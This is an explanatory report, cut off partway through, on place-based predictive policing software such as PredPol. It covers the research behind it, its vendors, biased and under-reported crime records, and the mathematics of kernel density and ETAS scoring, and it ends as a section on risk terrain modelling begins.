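# Predictive policing maps and the charge of racial and geographic profiling

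## What predictive policing by place is

Place-based predictive policing is the use of software to forecast where and when police will record crime, so that a department can send officers there in advance. The forecast reaches officers as a map. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe how this worked in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) between November 2011 and January 2013. Before a shift, a commander printed a map marked with twenty boxes, each 150 metres on a side (roughly a city block), and a list of the nearest cross streets. Officers received it at roll call. They were told to "get in the box" when they had time free and to decide for themselves what to do there. They logged their arrival and departure on the terminal in the car. Together the boxes covered less than half a square kilometre,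 or 0.38% of the largest division and 1.32% of the smallest.

Predictive policing by place marks areas on a patrol map, whereas person-based predictive policing scores named people for their risk of offending or becoming a victim. The best-known person-based example is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city's police ran from 2012 to 2019. It scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being involved in violence, as shooter or victim. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw the department's attention, according to the think tank R Street. Such a list puts a burden on the people it names, while a patrol map puts one on anyone who happens to be in a marked area.

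The boundary between predicting places and predicting people is less clear in practice than on paper. Mohler and colleagues also tested their software in Kent, England, against a police analyst who placed boxes on a map by hand. The analyst worked mainly from the homes, workplaces and associates of known repeat offenders, so the map of places depended on information about people. The software used only the date, time, type and address of each recorded crime.

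People also disagree about what the term "predictive policing" covers. David Weisburd, a criminologist, chaired the planning of a 2024 workshop for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. He said that his committee found no precise definition and that people often avoid the phrase even for tools that fit the usual definitions (*Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*, 2024). Hot spots policing means sending extra patrols to small areas with far more recorded crime than their surroundings. Police can do that with a wall map and pins. Forecasting software changes how they choose the areas and how often they update the choice.

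### Three ideas from criminology

The idea that past burglaries can help predict new ones comes from environmental criminology, the study of the settings in which crimes happen, according to Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University. His talk on the subject appears in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025).

Predictive policing by place starts from the finding that crime concentrates. A few blocks have a great deal of it, most have very little, and the high-crime blocks tend to stay that way. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University and a former police officer, attributes this to opportunity. He argues that some places offer more chances to commit a crime, and the level stays high until those chances change. Ferguson gives the example of a petrol station that is open late, where people gather and get into fights. If crime clusters like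 this, a patrol car driving at random spends most of its time where no crime was going to happen, and Mohler and colleagues cite research in which random patrol had a negligible effect.

After a crime, the chance of another one close by rises for a short time, which criminologists call the near-repeat effect. Ratcliffe and a colleague found that in the two weeks after a shooting in Philadelphia, another shooting within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected. That is an increase in a small risk, so the risk remains small, and most blocks with one recent shooting will not have a second within two weeks. Ferguson suggests that the same group may come back, or that the place may have some weakness that anyone can exploit. PredPol, the best-known commercial system, is based on this effect and uses mathematics from earthquake science, treating each crime as a tremor that may set off aftershocks.

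The last idea is that visible police deter crime. In an experiment in Philadelphia, new recruits patrolled sixty hot spots on foot for sixteen hours a day, five days a week, and those areas had 23% fewer crimes than the comparison areas. Few departments can afford that. Lawrence Sherman and Weisburd aimed for three hours of police presence a day at small clusters of addresses. They struggled to get officers to deliver even that much, but still measured significant drops in crime and in calls for help. The studies that Mohler and colleagues cite suggest that some offenders move to nearby areas, though too few to cancel the gain.

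The case for forecasting software is that patrol hours are scarce, so each one should go where the risk is highest that day. Mohler and colleagues estimate that an hour or two a day per hot spot is realistic for many forces, and they hypothesize that ranking places better would prevent more crime with the same number of officers. But if most of the risk stays on the same few blocks for years, last year's crime counts will find those blocks almost as well, and a daily forecast adds little. The software is worth paying for only to the extent that risk shifts from week to week and officers can follow it. R Street concludes that where place-based prediction has worked, it has largely reproduced hot spots policing, so it is hard to isolate what the algorithm adds "beyond a well-drawn pin map".

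### From pin maps to patrol software

Police forecast crime long before they had software for it. When Ratcliffe joined the police some forty years ago, the sergeant sent extra officers wherever trouble seemed likely. In the 1990s American departments began to put their crime records on computer maps, and the New York police built a management system, Compstat, around regular reviews of these maps. Its informal motto was "cops on the dots". When the trial began, each Los Angeles analyst still spent one and a half to two hours a day studying recent crime maps and reports before placing the boxes, mostly on small clusters of the latest crimes.

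The word "predictive" came into use in policing in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the LAPD, began working with federal officials on forecasting. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models. In 2011 it backed working programmes in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, and had the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluate them. Shreveport's police built their own statistical model.

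PredPol came out of a collaboration between the LAPD and the University of California, Los Angeles, that started around 2010. The first field trial began in the Foothill division in November 2011, and the company launched in 2012. R Street points out that several of the researchers who published the trial's results had a financial stake in the company, which is a reason to want independent tests of their claims. PredPol became the most widely used software of its kind in the United States. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) counted 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies over nearly three years, using PredPol output that reporters found on an unprotected server.

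The number of predictions varied oddly from town to town. Los Angeles received just over a thousand a day, while Niles, a small town in Illinois, received 231, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The price was modest for police equipment. Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, agreed to pay $20,500 for its first year and $15,500 for a second.

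Risk terrain modelling, one rival to PredPol, was developed by researchers at Rutgers University. It looks for physical features that go with crime, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant properties, so it can mark places where nobody has yet recorded an offence. Crime maps can also guide responses other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, the analysis showed that many aggravated assaults were happening in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green space.

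On 4 March 2021 PredPol became Geolitica, a contraction of "geographical analytics". In its announcement, Geolitica (2021) complained that "predictive policing" had come to include facial recognition and forecasts about individuals, neither of which it sold. It also said that it had never really been predicting, but "conducting risk assessments" of locations by time of day and day of the week. Ranking places by the risk of crime in the coming hours is still forecasting, whatever it is called. The announcement also gave a more substantial reason for the new name, which was that some customers had switched off the forecasts. They drew their own patrol boxes and used the software to pass instructions to officers and to report on where officers went. The following year Geolitica offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and San Ramon bought the cheapest. Only the most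 expensive included automated daily patrol guidance.

By then the LAPD had also left, dropping PredPol in 2020. Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023, having told customers little in public about what would come next. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter after its gunshot-detection microphones, hired Geolitica's engineers, took over its customers and began buying some of its intellectual property. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the purchase included none of the crime prediction code. SoundThinking needed that code less than most buyers would, because it had bought HunchLab, another forecasting product, in 2018.

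SoundThinking's current product is ResourceRouter. The company markets it as patrol management, but SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions* describe daily forecasts of patrol locations across a whole jurisdiction for all "Part 1" crimes, the FBI's category for more serious offences such as robbery, burglary and car theft. It therefore fits the definition of place-based prediction. SoundThinking (2025) reported in a press release that the number of ResourceRouter customers had more than doubled during 2024. The release gave no count but quoted police commanders in South Bend and East Chicago, Indiana. Under "predictive policing", the Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology, also lists the police departments of Worcester, Massachusetts (*Worcester Police Department*) and Rocky Mount, North Carolina (*Rocky Mount Police Department*) as users.

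Forecasting is now mostly one feature among many in police software rather than a separate product. At the 2024 workshop, Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, suggested that prediction would soon come "baked in" to software that officers use every day, whether or not their department had chosen it. In June 2026 SoundThinking announced Field Agent, an AI layer meant to draw on all of its public safety data, and in July R Street described the company as folding prediction into a wider suite of products. As a result, nobody can now count the departments that use place-based prediction by looking for the name of a forecasting product.

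### GeoAI and the two kinds of geographic profiling

GeoAI is artificial intelligence applied to geographic data, including for making maps. Janowicz (2023), in *Philosophical Foundations of GeoAI*, uses a stricter definition, under which GeoAI should build space, time and place into its methods rather than just apply ordinary AI to geography. Crime forecasting fits both definitions. It uses the address and time of each crime, lowers the estimated risk in a grid cell as days pass since the last crime there, and produces a map. The term "AI" fits less well. Mohler and colleagues call their system machine learning, but its central model fits on one line and has little in common with a modern neural network.

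The label is still useful because it points to errors that geographers know well. One is that results can change with the size and shape of the areas into which an analyst divides the land. In the trial, the researchers chose a 150-metre box to match a city block in Foothill, then used it everywhere else, including rural Kent. Janowicz also describes bias entering at three points, on the way from data to algorithm, from algorithm to user, and from the user's behaviour back to the data. With a patrol map, the data are crime records, the user is an officer, and the behaviour is a patrol that may generate new records. When those records send more patrols to the same place, the result is a feedback loop.

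Racial profiling means treating people as suspects because of their race or ethnicity. The Los Angeles software had no field for race, so if its maps burden one group more than others, they do so through location. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule burdens one group more heavily without mentioning that group. Showing profiling requires evidence of why an officer or department treated someone as a suspect, while showing disparate impact can start with a count of who bears the burden.

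In criminology, "geographic profiling" is a method detectives use to estimate where an unknown serial offender is likely to live, based on the sites of crimes that seem to be the same person's. The Canadian police officer and criminologist Kim Rossmo developed it in the 1990s. Critics of patrol maps use the phrase to mean treating people as suspects because of where they live or happen to be, and the rest of this report uses it in that sense. A box on a map does not do this by itself, but an officer does if they take someone's presence in the box as a reason to stop them. One early concern about these tools that Ferguson lists is that police would use forecasts of high crime to justify more stops.

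Canyu Gao, in the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Predictive Policing* (2026), argues that crime data reflect where police have been and whom they have arrested, so forecasts based on them repeat decades of heavy policing in communities of colour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy and wants cities to ban the software. A 2021 investigation by The Markup found that PredPol's predictions fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Defenders reply that police will always choose where to patrol, and that the fair comparison is with sergeants' hunches, which were also biased and which nobody could inspect. Mohler and colleagues found that their model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. Ratcliffe adds that more than 90% of shooting victims in Philadelphia were non-white and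 over half were shot within two blocks of home, and he sees such figures as a chance to protect people whom the police have served badly.

Whether the critics' argument applies depends partly on which records a tool uses. By Ferguson's account, the earthquake-inspired tool used reported incidents and calls for service but not arrests. The simplest version of the argument, that arrests lead to patrols and patrols to more arrests, therefore does not apply to it. Another version, which EFF also makes, still does. It holds that some neighbourhoods call the police more often than others, and that a forecast built on calls will send more patrols to them.

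## The police records that feed the forecast

A place-based forecast starts from a table of past crimes, which for PredPol held only their type, time and address. Geocoding software turns each address into map coordinates, which determine the grid cell that the crime counts towards. A crime missing from the table has no effect on the forecast, and a crime recorded with the wrong type or address can raise the wrong score. Police usually learn of burglaries and drug offences in different ways, so the two are missing from the table for different reasons.

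### One burglary and one drug offence

If someone breaks into an empty house and takes a laptop, the police will probably never know unless the family reports it. *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (Brantingham, 2018) describes three other ways they could find out. An officer might notice the broken door, catch the burglar inside, or find the laptop while searching someone for another reason. Police learn of few crimes in these ways. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and officers at the scene about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

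If the family calls the police, an officer comes to the house and decides what to write down. The officer might record the incident as vandalism or trespassing instead of burglary. Neither is on the FBI's Part 1 list, so a tool that forecasts burglary would not count it. The officer might also talk the family out of filing a report.

The recorded time and address can also be wrong. The family know only that the break-in happened between Friday evening and Sunday night, so any exact hour on the form is a guess, and a tool that forecasts each shift separately may count the crime towards the wrong one. Brantingham gives the example of a robbery in Los Angeles that a caller places at 1249 South Grand Avenue and arriving officers place at 1251. An error of one door rarely matters when cells are 150 metres wide, unless the border between two cells runs there. If the geocoding software cannot match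 an address, the crime may be mapped to another part of the city or left off the map.

Suppose that on the same weekend, in the same street, a man is carrying a small bag of cocaine in his jacket. Nobody has lost anything, so nobody is likely to call the police. They will learn of it only if an officer stops and searches him. The officer can then let him go, record possession, or record an intent to sell. Any record will show the time and place of the search. If he were walking through a neighbourhood where officers rarely stop anyone, the offence would probably not be recorded.

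Burglaries are normally reported incidents, which enter police records because a victim or witness reports them. Drug offences are normally discovered incidents, recorded because officers were there to see them. The number of recorded burglaries in a neighbourhood depends on how many happen, how many victims call and what officers write down, while the number of recorded drug offences depends much more on how many officers are around and whom they search. Extra patrols probably do little to change how many people report burglaries, but they do raise the number of drug offences that officers find. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) proves that a forecast built on discovered incidents can keep sending police back to the same place.

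### How much crime the police never hear about

The US Justice Department measures crime in two ways (Remrey and Tinney 2026, *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*). The FBI collects data on incidents from police departments. The Bureau of Justice Statistics interviews a large national sample of households about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen 2025) contains the latest full set of rates for how often victims report crimes to the police.

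| Type of crime | Share that police heard about, 2023 | Share that police heard about, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

People report about three in four car thefts to the police but only about two in five burglaries. Some who don't report a crime say they fear reprisals, while others think the police could not or would not help, or see the crime as trivial or a private matter.

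The burglary rate barely changed between the two years, but the robbery and rape rates changed by more than 20 points in opposite directions. Victims' habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. The 2024 rates are less precise than usual because the Bureau split its sample between an old questionnaire and a new one, and these rates come from the half that answered the old one.

The new questionnaire has since replaced the old one. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives counts of crimes for 2025 but no reporting rates, and the final report is due in 2027. Jeff Asher, a crime analyst, points out that the new questionnaire picks up more crime, mostly of the kinds that victims often keep to themselves (*The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of*, 2026). For 2024, the old version gave an estimate of about 561,000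 rapes and sexual assaults and the new one about 911,000, but their robbery estimates were almost the same. The police therefore probably hear about an even smaller share of some crimes than the table suggests.

Unreported crimes distort a patrol map when reporting rates differ from place to place. If victims everywhere reported 41% of burglaries, about the same share would be missing from every neighbourhood's records, and the ranking of neighbourhoods would hardly change. But suppose that districts A and B each have 80 burglaries in a year, and that residents report 75% of them in A and 50% in B. The police then have 60 burglaries on record in A and 40 in B. If they divide patrols in proportion, A gets six patrols for every four in B, although the split should be even because both districts have the same amount of crime. B would need 120 burglaries before its records matched A's.

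It is hard to say in advance which neighbourhoods would be in B's position. People in poor or mainly Black neighbourhoods often have less reason to trust the police, which might lead them to report less crime. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, cite survey research suggesting that groups with a worse opinion of their local police are less likely to report crimes they witness. But Brantingham notes that in national victim surveys, white victims leave more crimes unreported than Black or Latino victims do. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, review research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, against 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Their review found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and its reporting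 rate.

If Black residents call the police more often, their neighbourhoods get the extra patrols that EFF warns about. If they call less often, their neighbourhoods will look safer than they are, and victims there will get less protection.

### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known test of biased records, Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), used discovered incidents. It ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's records of drug crime. Lum was a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit, and Isaac was a doctoral student in political science.

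To tell whether the records were skewed, they needed an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police. They combined a synthetic population, a made-up list of residents whose characteristics match those of Oakland's real population, with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which people answer questions about their own drug use. That gave them an estimated number of drug users living in each square of a grid over the city.

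Drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly and varied mostly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm forecast drug crime for every day of 2011, using the previous six months of police records each time, according to their slides on the study. It marked the squares that were already overrepresented in those records. Had police followed the forecasts, Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Low-income households would also have been targeted disproportionately. The survey data implied that all these racial groups used drugs at about the same rate.

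That simulation assumed that extra patrols add nothing to the records. In another, the researchers added 20% to the number of crimes observed in each square on the days when the algorithm marked it, and fed the larger numbers into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between marked and unmarked squares became much larger than in the original simulation. The 20% was an assumption, since the study did not measure how many more offences officers record when software sends them somewhere. The simulation does show that the algorithm could not distinguish a rise in crime from a rise in recorded crime caused by extra policing.

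The obvious weakness is that the estimate of drug use counts people where they live, while police find drugs where people carry and sell them. In its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, HRDAG answers that about 65% of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors, often at home. That doesn't account for the other third or so of the records, and open-air dealing may well cluster on a few streets. Still, dealing would have to be very concentrated to produce a 200-fold difference when use is roughly even, so it seems safe to conclude that the records overstate the concentration of drug crime, though not by exactly how much.

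PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crime. It said it left out drug offences and traffic citations to "remove officer bias from the equation", and it did not use arrests either. HRDAG answered that it had chosen drug crime because police records of it can be checked against an independent survey. It added that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and so resembled PredPol's inputs more than critics assumed. It also noted that others could try to predict drug crime, as entrants had to do in a forecasting contest the National Institute of Justice was running in 2016. More broadly, HRDAG claimed that any police data will be uneven, because either police attention or residents' willingness to report crime varies.

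PredPol's argument is stronger when it comes to its own product. Oakland's drug records were skewed mainly because officers looked for drugs in some places and not in others, but officers do not have to go looking for most burglaries. The study therefore does not show that PredPol's burglary maps were skewed. Oakland also never used the software. The city budgeted $158,400 for it over two years and then cancelled, according to *Setting the record straight on predictive policing and race*, a reply to critics in The Appeal.

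But PredPol's reply covers only tools that leave out incidents discovered by officers, and some tools include them. The Shreveport police's statistical model counted juvenile arrests in the previous six months and considered whether people on probation or parole lived in a map cell. PredPol also assumes that the data are clean once officers' discoveries are left out, and the Bogotá study tests that assumption.

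### Victim reports in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues studied what happens when a forecast uses only victim reports, so they needed reporting rates for different parts of one city. The US survey has them only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. They used Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across the city's 19 urban districts twice a year. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

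Usaquén, in the north of the city, had the highest share of crime victims, at 18% of residents, and the lowest reporting rate, at 13%. In Kennedy, 13% of residents had been victims, and 28% of those victims reported the crime. So for every 1,000 residents, Usaquén had 180 victims and about 23 reports, while Kennedy had 130 victims and about 36 reports. Police records alone would therefore make Kennedy look more dangerous than Usaquén.

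The researchers simulated six years of crime in the city, matching each district's population and share of victims. They then deleted crimes at random until each district's reporting rate matched the survey. This gave them a full list of crimes, which no police force has, and a list of reported ones. They fitted a model like PredPol's to each list and had it choose 50 one-square-kilometre hot spots a day for 189 days. They repeated the whole process 50 times.

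With the full list of crimes, the model gave every district about the right number of hot spots. With reported crimes only, Usaquén got 20% of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy got 126%. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, a district where 15% of victims reported, needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model would mark it as a hot spot. A much simpler method, a moving average of past crime counts in each cell, produced similar distortions, so the cause was the data and not PredPol's mathematics.

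The researchers tried to correct the forecast by dividing each district's predicted crime by its exact reporting rate, which real police would not have. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the right total, but it often picked the wrong cells. Suppose two cells in Usaquén each have eight crimes, and victims happen to report two from one cell and none from the other. Dividing by the district's 13% reporting rate raises the two to about fifteen and leaves the zero at zero. To correct a map cell by cell, a city would need separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

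The researchers generated the simulated crimes with the same kind of model that they used to forecast them, which made forecasting easier than it would be in a real city. The simulation also used cells far larger than a 150-metre prediction box, gave every crime within a district the same chance of reaching the police, and assumed that patrols changed neither crime nor reporting. The size of the error is specific to Bogotá, where victims report crimes less often than Americans do, but the mechanism behind it requires only that reporting rates differ between neighbourhoods. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos, 2018) describes a model of the same family built for use in Bogotá and reports partial results from the field.

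More recently, *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for possible gaps by grouping areas with similar crime records and flagging any whose reporting pattern differs from that of its peers. The paper states that a flag is not an estimate of missing crime. A flag could help a city decide where to run a survey, but not how to correct the forecast.

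### When the police change the record

Crimes can be missing from police records because victims don't report them or because police don't record them. Research often treats the two as one problem, because police forces rarely release the data needed to separate them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* describes one area where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all.

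Richardson and colleagues looked for places where bad records might have fed predictive software. They found thirteen US jurisdictions, including New York, Chicago and New Orleans, where police had developed or used predictive tools in the same period that investigators or courts documented corrupt, racially biased or illegal policing. Records from that period were available to the software in nine of the jurisdictions, and the evidence was inconclusive in the other four.

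Pressure from above can lead police to undercount the crimes that victims report and overcount those that officers discover themselves, as happened in New York. More than a hundred retired captains and higher-ranking officers told researchers that the demand for falling crime numbers had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, which kept serious crimes out of the records. Officers who had to meet quotas for arrests and summonses planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records, which added drug crimes that had not happened.

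Misrecording can also affect data on violent crime, which vendors treat as reliable. The LAPD recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and the error came to light only in 2015, when the department was already using PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence showing whether those records went into the software.

The study shows that tainted records were within reach of predictive tools, but seldom that the tools used them. Its clearest case is Chicago, and most of its case-study evidence concerns software that scores people. The closest case for place-based tools is Maricopa County, Arizona, where police had a documented record of bias against Latino residents and the Mesa and Glendale police departments used such tools. The study could not establish what data went into them. It also notes that a court can order a department to change its practices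 while the department's existing records go uncorrected. PredPol suggested using two to five years of past crimes, so a customer's forecasts could draw on records from before a reform for years after it.

Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a co-founder of PredPol, asked how much this kind of distortion would affect the software. He assumed that a biased officer acts against the interests of people in a group he looks down on. The officer downgrades crimes against them, which makes the area look safer and brings fewer patrols. He also exaggerates crimes they are suspected of, perhaps recording a trespass as a burglary, which brings more patrols. Since police learn of most crimes from the public, they meet victims far more often than they catch suspects. Brantingham therefore expects that bias in burglary records would usually leave minority neighbourhoods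 with too little policing. He admits that precise figures on how police learn of crimes are hard to find.

He then simulated 620 crimes in one location and fitted PredPol's model to them. The model estimates how much crime the place has in ordinary times, how many further crimes each one sets off, and how quickly that effect fades. He deleted between 2% and 20% of the crimes at random, as if officers had downgraded them, and refitted the model. The estimate of ordinary crime fell steadily as he deleted more, but until the deletions approached 20%, nearly all the changes were no bigger than the differences between unbiased simulations. Adding crimes, as if officers had upgraded them from something minor, had a noticeable effect once the additions passed about 5%.

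Brantingham correctly concludes that modest bias would be hard to tell apart from natural variation, but it can still do harm. Random variation raises a location's score in some months and lowers it in others, and these changes roughly cancel out over a year. But if officers downgrade a tenth of the burglaries in one neighbourhood, its scores are too low all year. Reporting gaps can also be much larger than any bias he tested. In the two-district example, B has a third fewer recorded burglaries than A, although the same number took place in both.

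Downgrading crimes is more likely to remove a location from the map if its score is near the cut-off. If the software marks twenty boxes, the location with the highest score will stay on the map even if officers downgrade many of its crimes, while the one in twentieth place can drop out after a few. Brantingham acknowledges that his assumption that every crime is equally likely to be downgraded is unrealistic. Officers might be more likely to downgrade a burglary that happens soon after another against the same group. That would remove runs of crimes close together in time, which PredPol's model uses to estimate how much one crime raises the risk of the next.

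## How the software scores each place

Once the crimes are mapped, the software divides the city into cells and gives each one a score. With PredPol's 150-metre cells, the LAPD's Southwest division, which covers 34 square kilometres, has about 1,500 cells, and the larger Foothill division has about 5,300. The simplest score is the number of crimes recorded in the cell over the past week or month.

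Simple counts work poorly because crimes are rare compared with the number of cells. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli, 2025) divided four US cities into cells of 0.2 square kilometres, about nine times the size of a PredPol box, and examined burglaries, car thefts, assaults, robberies and homicides in 12-hour periods. In a typical period, between 98% and 99.4% of the cells had none of these crimes. A count over a few days therefore leaves almost every cell tied at zero, while a count over several years breaks the ties but barely reflects last week's crimes. Scoring methods fill in the zeros with other information, and they differ mainly in where they get it.

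### Spreading each crime over its surroundings

Kernel density estimation (KDE) uses the surrounding area. It places a smooth bump over every recorded crime and adds the bumps together, so a street corner with no crimes of its own still gets a high score if several happened close by. For a point with coordinates x and y, the score is:

f(x, y) = 1/(n·h²) · Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h, (y − yᵢ)/h)

Here n is the number of crimes, xᵢ and yᵢ are the coordinates of crime i, and the sum runs over all the crimes. K is the kernel, which gives the bump its shape, often a bell curve. The bandwidth, h, sets how far the bump spreads.

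If a corner has one burglary 100 metres away and another 400 metres away, a bell-shaped kernel with a bandwidth of 100 metres counts the nearer one 61% as much as a burglary on the corner itself, and the farther one almost not at all. With a bandwidth of 300 metres, the figures are 95% and 41%. A larger bandwidth also makes the bump around each burglary lower as well as wider, because dividing by the square of the bandwidth keeps the bump's volume the same. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2018) write in *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* that a small bandwidth gives small, spiky hot spots and a large one gives bigger, smoother ones. Whether a quiet block two streets from a cluster of burglaries falls inside a hot spot can therefore depend on the bandwidth.

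Researchers have usually picked the bandwidth more or less arbitrarily. A study of snatch thefts in Kyoto, for example, used the average distance from each crime to its twentieth nearest neighbour. Hu and colleagues instead tested bandwidths by removing one burglary from the data, estimating the density at its location from all the others, and repeating this for every burglary. The best bandwidth is the one that gives the removed burglaries the highest density overall. Without the removal, the best bandwidth would always be zero, because a spike at each past burglary fits the past data perfectly, even though it gives every other place a score of zero.

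An ordinary KDE ignores dates. If it runs on a month of records, a burglary from 29 days ago counts as much as yesterday's, and one from 32 days ago does not count. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) use a KDE on one month of crimes to represent ordinary hot spots policing. Hu and colleagues added time as a third dimension, so that a burglary counts for less with time as well as distance. They also allowed different bandwidths from east to west and from north to south, since roads can stretch a cluster in one direction.

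The researchers tried the method on 3,575 residential burglaries in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in 2011. Points scattered at random also form clumps, so to check which hot spots were real, they scattered burglaries at random over the city's residential land 1,000 times. They kept only the locations where the real density was higher than in 95% of the random versions. This is a fairly low bar, because nobody expects burglaries to be spread evenly over all homes, and a 5% error rate across thousands of cells still produces many false hot spots.

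### Treating burglaries like earthquakes

PredPol's ETAS model builds the near-repeat effect into the score. For each cell, it calculates a rate of crime at time t from that cell's own history:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The score, λ (lambda), is the expected number of recorded crimes per day in that cell. The background rate, μ (mu), is constant over time but differs between cells. Each past crime in the cell adds to the score, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. θ (theta) is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off, and ω (omega) sets how quickly that effect fades. The rate jumps by θω just after a crime, and this increase then shrinks by the same proportion every day.

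Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. Ten burglaries then set off three more on average, those three set off about one more, and the chain dies out because θ is below 1. Each burglary at first raises the cell's rate by 0.03 crimes a day, and this increase halves about every seven days.

Now compare two cells. Cell A has a background rate of 0.02, or about seven burglaries a year, and had burglaries one day ago and three days ago. Cell B has a background rate of 0.05, or about eighteen a year, and has had none lately. A's score is 0.02 + 0.03·exp(−0.1) + 0.03·exp(−0.3), which comes to 0.02 + 0.027 + 0.022, or about 0.069. B's score is just its background rate. If neither cell has a new burglary, the scores change like this:

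| Days from now | Score of cell A | Score of cell B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 14 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.022 | 0.050 |

A leads for about five days and then falls behind B. Another burglary in A on day 14 would lift its score to 0.062 and put it back in the lead. The ranking depends heavily on the parameters. If θ were 0.15 instead of 0.3, A would score only 0.045 today, and B would lead throughout.

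The software therefore has to estimate the parameters from data. In the trial, Mohler and colleagues used the latest 365 days of records to estimate a background rate for each cell, along with a θ and an ω shared by all the cells. Police records don't include which burglaries were aftershocks and which would have happened anyway. If they did, a few averages would be enough to estimate the parameters. The software instead uses expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess at the parameters and then alternates between two steps.

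The expectation step attributes part of each crime to the background rate and the rest to earlier crimes in the cell. The two burglaries in cell A happened two days apart. Just before the second, the cell's rate was about 0.045, with 0.020 from the background and 0.025 from the first burglary. The second burglary therefore counts as 45% background and 55% aftershock.

The maximisation step treats these fractions as if they were real counts:

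- θ becomes the total of the aftershock fractions divided by the number of crimes. If there were 1,000 crimes and the fractions add up to 300, θ is 0.3.
- ω becomes one divided by the average gap between a crime and its aftershocks, with each gap weighted by its fraction. An average gap of ten days gives 0.1.
- A cell's μ becomes the total of its background fractions divided by 365.

The software uses the new parameters to recalculate the fractions, uses those fractions to recalculate the parameters, and repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change. In the trial, it did this every morning at 4 a.m. and then ranked the cells.

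The calculation cannot establish that one crime led to another, although the word "aftershock" suggests it. If a holiday empties a street for two weeks and several burglars notice independently, their burglaries come close together and the procedure counts some of them as aftershocks of the others. Mohler and colleagues note that a patrol might interrupt a chain of crimes, but the model has no term for the police. The sum also covers only crimes in the same cell, so if the border between two cells runs down the middle of a road, a burglary on one side adds nothing to the score of the cell on the other, whereas a KDE would count it.

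*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* points out that a model like this forecasts where incidents will be reported or discovered, rather than where crime will happen. A cell whose residents report only half their burglaries therefore gets, on average, about half the score it should.

The background rate seems to determine most of the ranking, although the aftershock part of the formula got most of the attention. In Southwest, 97% of the boxes that the model chose for a given shift were chosen again for the same shift the next day, and 62% were still on the list thirty days later. For the human analyst, who followed the latest crimes, the next-day figure was 27%. Because the model's list changes so little, the map officers receive each morning mostly shows places that have had a lot of recorded crime all year.

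### Scoring bars, bus stops and foreclosures

Risk terrain modelling scores a place by the features around it rather than by its own past crimes. *Risk Terrain Modeling for Spatial Risk Assessment* (Caplan, Kennedy and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with the 17,682 burglaries reported in Chicago in 2013.

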